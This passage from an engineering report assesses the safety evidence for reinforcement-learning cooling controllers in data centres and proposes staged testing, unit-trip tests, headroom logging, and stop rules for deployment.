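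The policy doesn't seem to have saved energy by letting the room get warmer. Compared with the conventional controller over 48 hours, it ran the fans more slowly and opened the water valves slightly further, and the air reaching the servers was slightly cooler. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the two periods were more than six weeks apart, but it is better evidence about the temperature margin than the energy figures. The policy also kept the air below its 25 °C limit throughout the 2,000 hours. For part of that time, including a 14-day run, conventional controllers still ran six of the ten units in one room and could have compensated for the policy's mistakes.

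The operator wouldn't risk other methods on live equipment, so the researchers built a test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit. They ran seven controllers for six hours at each of three loads, with a stricter limit of 22 °C. Two learned controllers, CCA and CQL, used little energy but exceeded the limit, so an operator who compared only energy could have chosen an unsafe one. Zhan and colleagues' own policy had no violations. Multiplying its temperature penalty by 5 or 10 also caused none and made little difference to energy use. This suggests that the limit wasn't restricting savings at those loads, so the test may not show how well the penalty works when the limit does restrict them. Because the room had only one cooling unit, the test also couldn't show whether a controller reduces redundancy.

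In 2024 Meta reported on a pilot that had been running in one of its data-centre regions since 2021. A policy trained in a physics-based simulator sets how much air the supply fans deliver. The simulator allowed training on conditions missing from the site's records, an advantage over learning from logs alone. On average, fan energy fell by 20% and water use by 4%. Meta says temperatures never went out of specification, but it doesn't describe any fan failures or say how many fans were in reserve. It has begun to extend the method to its other existing data centres.

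In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) test each command in a digital twin, a simulation updated with sensor data, before sending it to the plant. A program corrects unsafe commands, and an engineer can approve, change or reject the result. On a real cooling system, this cut energy use by up to 4.09% without breaking the site's service agreements. However, the policies also train in the twin, so a modelling error could cause the policy to choose a bad command and the check to miss it. Zhang and colleagues also cite industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI-based decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024.

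Phaidra (2026), a company that sells learned controllers, describes how better control can create a safety margin that energy saving may then use up. In liquid-cooled data centres, conventional controllers respond three to five minutes late because they act only after the coolant warms, so operators overcool as a precaution. Phaidra's controller monitors the power drawn by the servers and responds within ten seconds. In live tests, it reduced temperature overshoots by 75 to 80%. The company says that operators can therefore supply warmer water, which saves chiller energy. But if the learned controller fails, the conventional one will start from warmer water and produce overshoots four to five times as large. Before operators adopt a higher water temperature, they need to test the conventional controller at that temperature.

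These are the company's own claims, and independent evidence is scarce. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, deployment evidence has not kept pace with the algorithms. More evidence may come from a trial of AI cooling control that NTT Data and Daikin planned to start in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*. None of the operators described here reports an outage caused by its learned controller, but this is only weak evidence that none occurred, because the operators choose what to publish.

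### What a clean record proves

Suppose violations happen independently at a constant rate λ. The chance of seeing none in a time t is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when

λ ≈ 3 / t

A record of 2,000 hours without a violation excludes, at 95% confidence, only rates above 3 / 2,000 an hour, or about 13 a year. Excluding a rate above one a year takes three years without a violation, and excluding one above one in ten years takes thirty. If Meta's statement covers about three years of its pilot, it excludes a rate above about one violation a year in that region.

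Even this assumes that the hours are independent tests. The 2,000 hours contain 24,000 five-minute steps, but the room at 12:05 is almost the same as at 12:00, so counting steps would greatly overstate the evidence. Violations also tend to cluster in conditions such as heatwaves, and a record from mild weather provides almost no evidence about those. Luo and colleagues' trials took place between the hottest and coldest seasons, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, and their analysis excluded the two hours after each switch between controllers. Excluding those hours is sensible for measuring energy, but a safety record should include them because a handover can cause trouble.

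Spare capacity gets even less testing. With four units running, the example plant has about four unit failures a year, so 2,000 hours contain 0.9 failures on average. There is a 40% chance that they contain none. The table shows how likely different policies are to finish 2,000 hours without overheating the room:

| Policy in the example plant (illustrative) | Overheating events a year | Chance of a clean 2,000 hours |
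|---|---|---|
| All five units always running | 0 | 100% |
| Spare idle above 29 °C for a tenth of the time | 0.4 | 91% |
| Spare idle above 29 °C for half the time | 2 | 63% |
| Spare idle above 29 °C all the time | 4 | 40% |

A policy that always runs the plant without redundancy would still have a clean record two times in five. One that does so a tenth of the time would nearly always have a clean record. Operators therefore can't judge redundancy by waiting to see whether the room overheats.

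### Advice first, then partial control

A new controller should at first only recommend commands, as Google's did. It calculates a command at every step while the existing controller runs the plant. Engineers can then count how many of its commands would have broken a limit and how often it would have stopped a unit. They can also calculate how warm the room would have become after a failure.

*Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* is a good model for this stage, although it involved neither reinforcement learning nor live control. It replayed a year of records from the Frontier supercomputer and looked for small changes that would have saved energy. Each change could raise the coolant temperature by at most 1.5 °C and had to keep every loop's flow at or above 90% of its recorded value. The program checked that each proposed state resembled past operation and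 logged every proposal for engineers to review. It identified 85 MWh of waste and estimated that such changes could have recovered up to 96% of it. That saving is less than 2% of the energy that cooling and other supporting equipment used that year, so very cautious changes may not save much at an efficient site.

Advisory operation cannot reveal all of a policy's errors, because the old controller keeps the plant in its usual states. For example, a policy in control might gradually warm the room and then stop a unit, but in advisory operation the policy cannot warm the room. The next stage should therefore give the policy control of part of the plant, as Zhan and colleagues' operator did. The conventional controllers on the other units can still make up for the policy's errors, so success at this stage justifies testing full control but does not show that full control is safe.

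### Tripping units on purpose

Operators can test redundancy directly by switching off a running unit. If n trips under similar conditions all end without overheating, the highest chance of overheating that they fail to exclude, at 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trips without overheating | Chance of overheating per failure not yet excluded | Time for as many natural failures, at four a year |
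|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3 months |
| 10 | 26% | 2.5 years |
| 30 | 10% | 7.5 years |
| 59 | 5% | about 15 years |

The temperature curves from a few well-measured trips can reveal a model error that dozens of pass-or-fail results might miss. When one of four fully loaded units stops, the model of the example plant predicts 3 °C of warming. If a trip from 25 °C warms the room by 4 °C instead, the test still passes because the room stays well below 32 °C. But the heat load, the heat capacity or the start time in the model must be wrong, and the 29 °C ceiling is about a degree too high.

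The test itself needs a safety margin in case the spare fails. If the spare hasn't delivered any cooling after 120 seconds, operators can restart the unit they switched off, which takes another 120 seconds. The room warms by 6 °C over those 240 seconds, so the test should start at 26 °C or below. Starting at 28 °C would take the room to 34 °C if the spare failed. For warmer starts, operators should first reduce the computing load or have an automatic load cut ready. They should take the same precaution when testing the loss of a power supply that several units share.

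Engineers should run these tests on the complete installed system, because software between the policy and the equipment can change its response. Zhan and colleagues' system, for example, sends the average of the policy's latest five outputs to prevent abrupt changes. With a command every five minutes, a sudden change in the policy's output takes 20 minutes to reach its full effect. That delay is harmless in normal operation but too long after a failure, so emergency commands have to bypass the averaging.

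The fallback controller needs its own tests. Operators can cut the connection to the learned controller, freeze a sensor reading or force a handover, starting each time from the warmest state the policy may reach. They can also isolate the equipment and send an unsafe command that bypasses the first layer of verification, to check whether the second layer blocks it.

### A log of remaining headroom

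Between trips, the most useful quantity to record is the headroom that would remain after one failure. For the example plant, the redundancy constraint gives

headroom = 32 − T − 120 × D / 10,000

where T is the air temperature and D is the cooling shortfall in kilowatts after losing one unit. It should appear in the log at every step, along with the number of units running and the number of spares that are ready to start.

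Suppose the headroom was below zero for 60 of the 2,000 hours. The chance of a unit failing during those 60 hours is about 2.7%, so the temperature record would almost certainly show no problem. The headroom log would show it in the first of those hours. Operators should look at the lowest headroom and the time it spent below zero, not the average.

As in the simulated tests, the log should also record each time the shield intervenes and which limit triggered it. More frequent interventions can mean that the plant has changed or that the policy is running it closer to a limit. If the shield never intervenes, the policy may be staying well within its limits, or the shield may have stopped working. Engineers can find out whether the shield still works by regularly sending it unsafe test commands that never reach the equipment.

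A record applies to only one version of the policy. Zhan and colleagues suggest collecting new data every few months and retraining the policy on them, which helps it adapt as the plant changes. However, the retrained policy may use different safety margins, so operators should repeat the trips and the fallback tests and start a new record.

Headroom also matters when calculating the energy saving. In the example plant, going from five units at 24 °C to four units at 29 °C saves 35 kW, and an operator could get all of that by changing two settings in the old program. To find out what the learned policy contributes, engineers should compare it with a conventional controller running the same number of units at the same air temperature. Zhan and colleagues' 48-hour comparison comes close to this for temperature.

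### Widening the operating range

Google's plan to widen its controller's range as the technology matured is reasonable, but "matured" needs a definition that operators can check. They should agree on the rules before the first trial, when nobody yet has savings to defend:

- Change one limit at a time and by a small step, such as 0.5 °C.
- Before each step, pass the unit trips and fallback tests from the new limit.
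- Wait until the record for the present range includes hot weather and high load.
- Don't widen the range if the headroom has fallen below zero or the shield has begun to intervene more often.
- Let a named engineer approve each change, and give neither the policy nor its training program any way to alter the limits.
- Return to the narrower range automatically when a unit is out for maintenance or a sensor is in doubt.

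A high energy saving shouldn't be a reason to widen the range, and the gain from each step may be small. In the example plant, running half a degree warmer saves 2 kW, or less than 1% of the cooling power, which may not justify another round of tests.

### Results that should stop deployment

Operators should also decide in advance which results will end learned control, so that a good energy figure doesn't influence the decision:

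| Check | Result that should stop deployment |
|---|---|
| Headroom log | below zero at any step while all units are in working order |
| Unit trip | the air exceeds its limit, or warms by more than the model and its stated error allow |
| Timed start of the spare | it fails to start, or takes longer than the shield assumes |
| Fallback test | the fallback doesn't take over, or can't recover from a state the policy may reach |
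| Unsafe test command | it passes every layer of verification |
| Energy use at equal headroom | no saving beyond the measurement error |

Unless the sensor was at fault, a single negative headroom reading means the shield didn't work, even if no unit failed, because the shield exists to prevent that state. If a simpler controller could deliver the same saving, that isn't a safety failure, but the operator is accepting the risks of a complicated controller for no extra saving.

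After a stop, the conventional controller should return the plant to its original margins, which in the example plant means five units at 24 °C. Keeping the learned policy's temperature and leaving the spare idle would leave the risk unchanged. Engineers then need to find the cause, correct it and repeat the tests before the policy takes control again. If the same failure would have happened under the conventional controller, such as a spare that doesn't start, the policy didn't cause it, but it still can't safely idle that spare until it is repaired.
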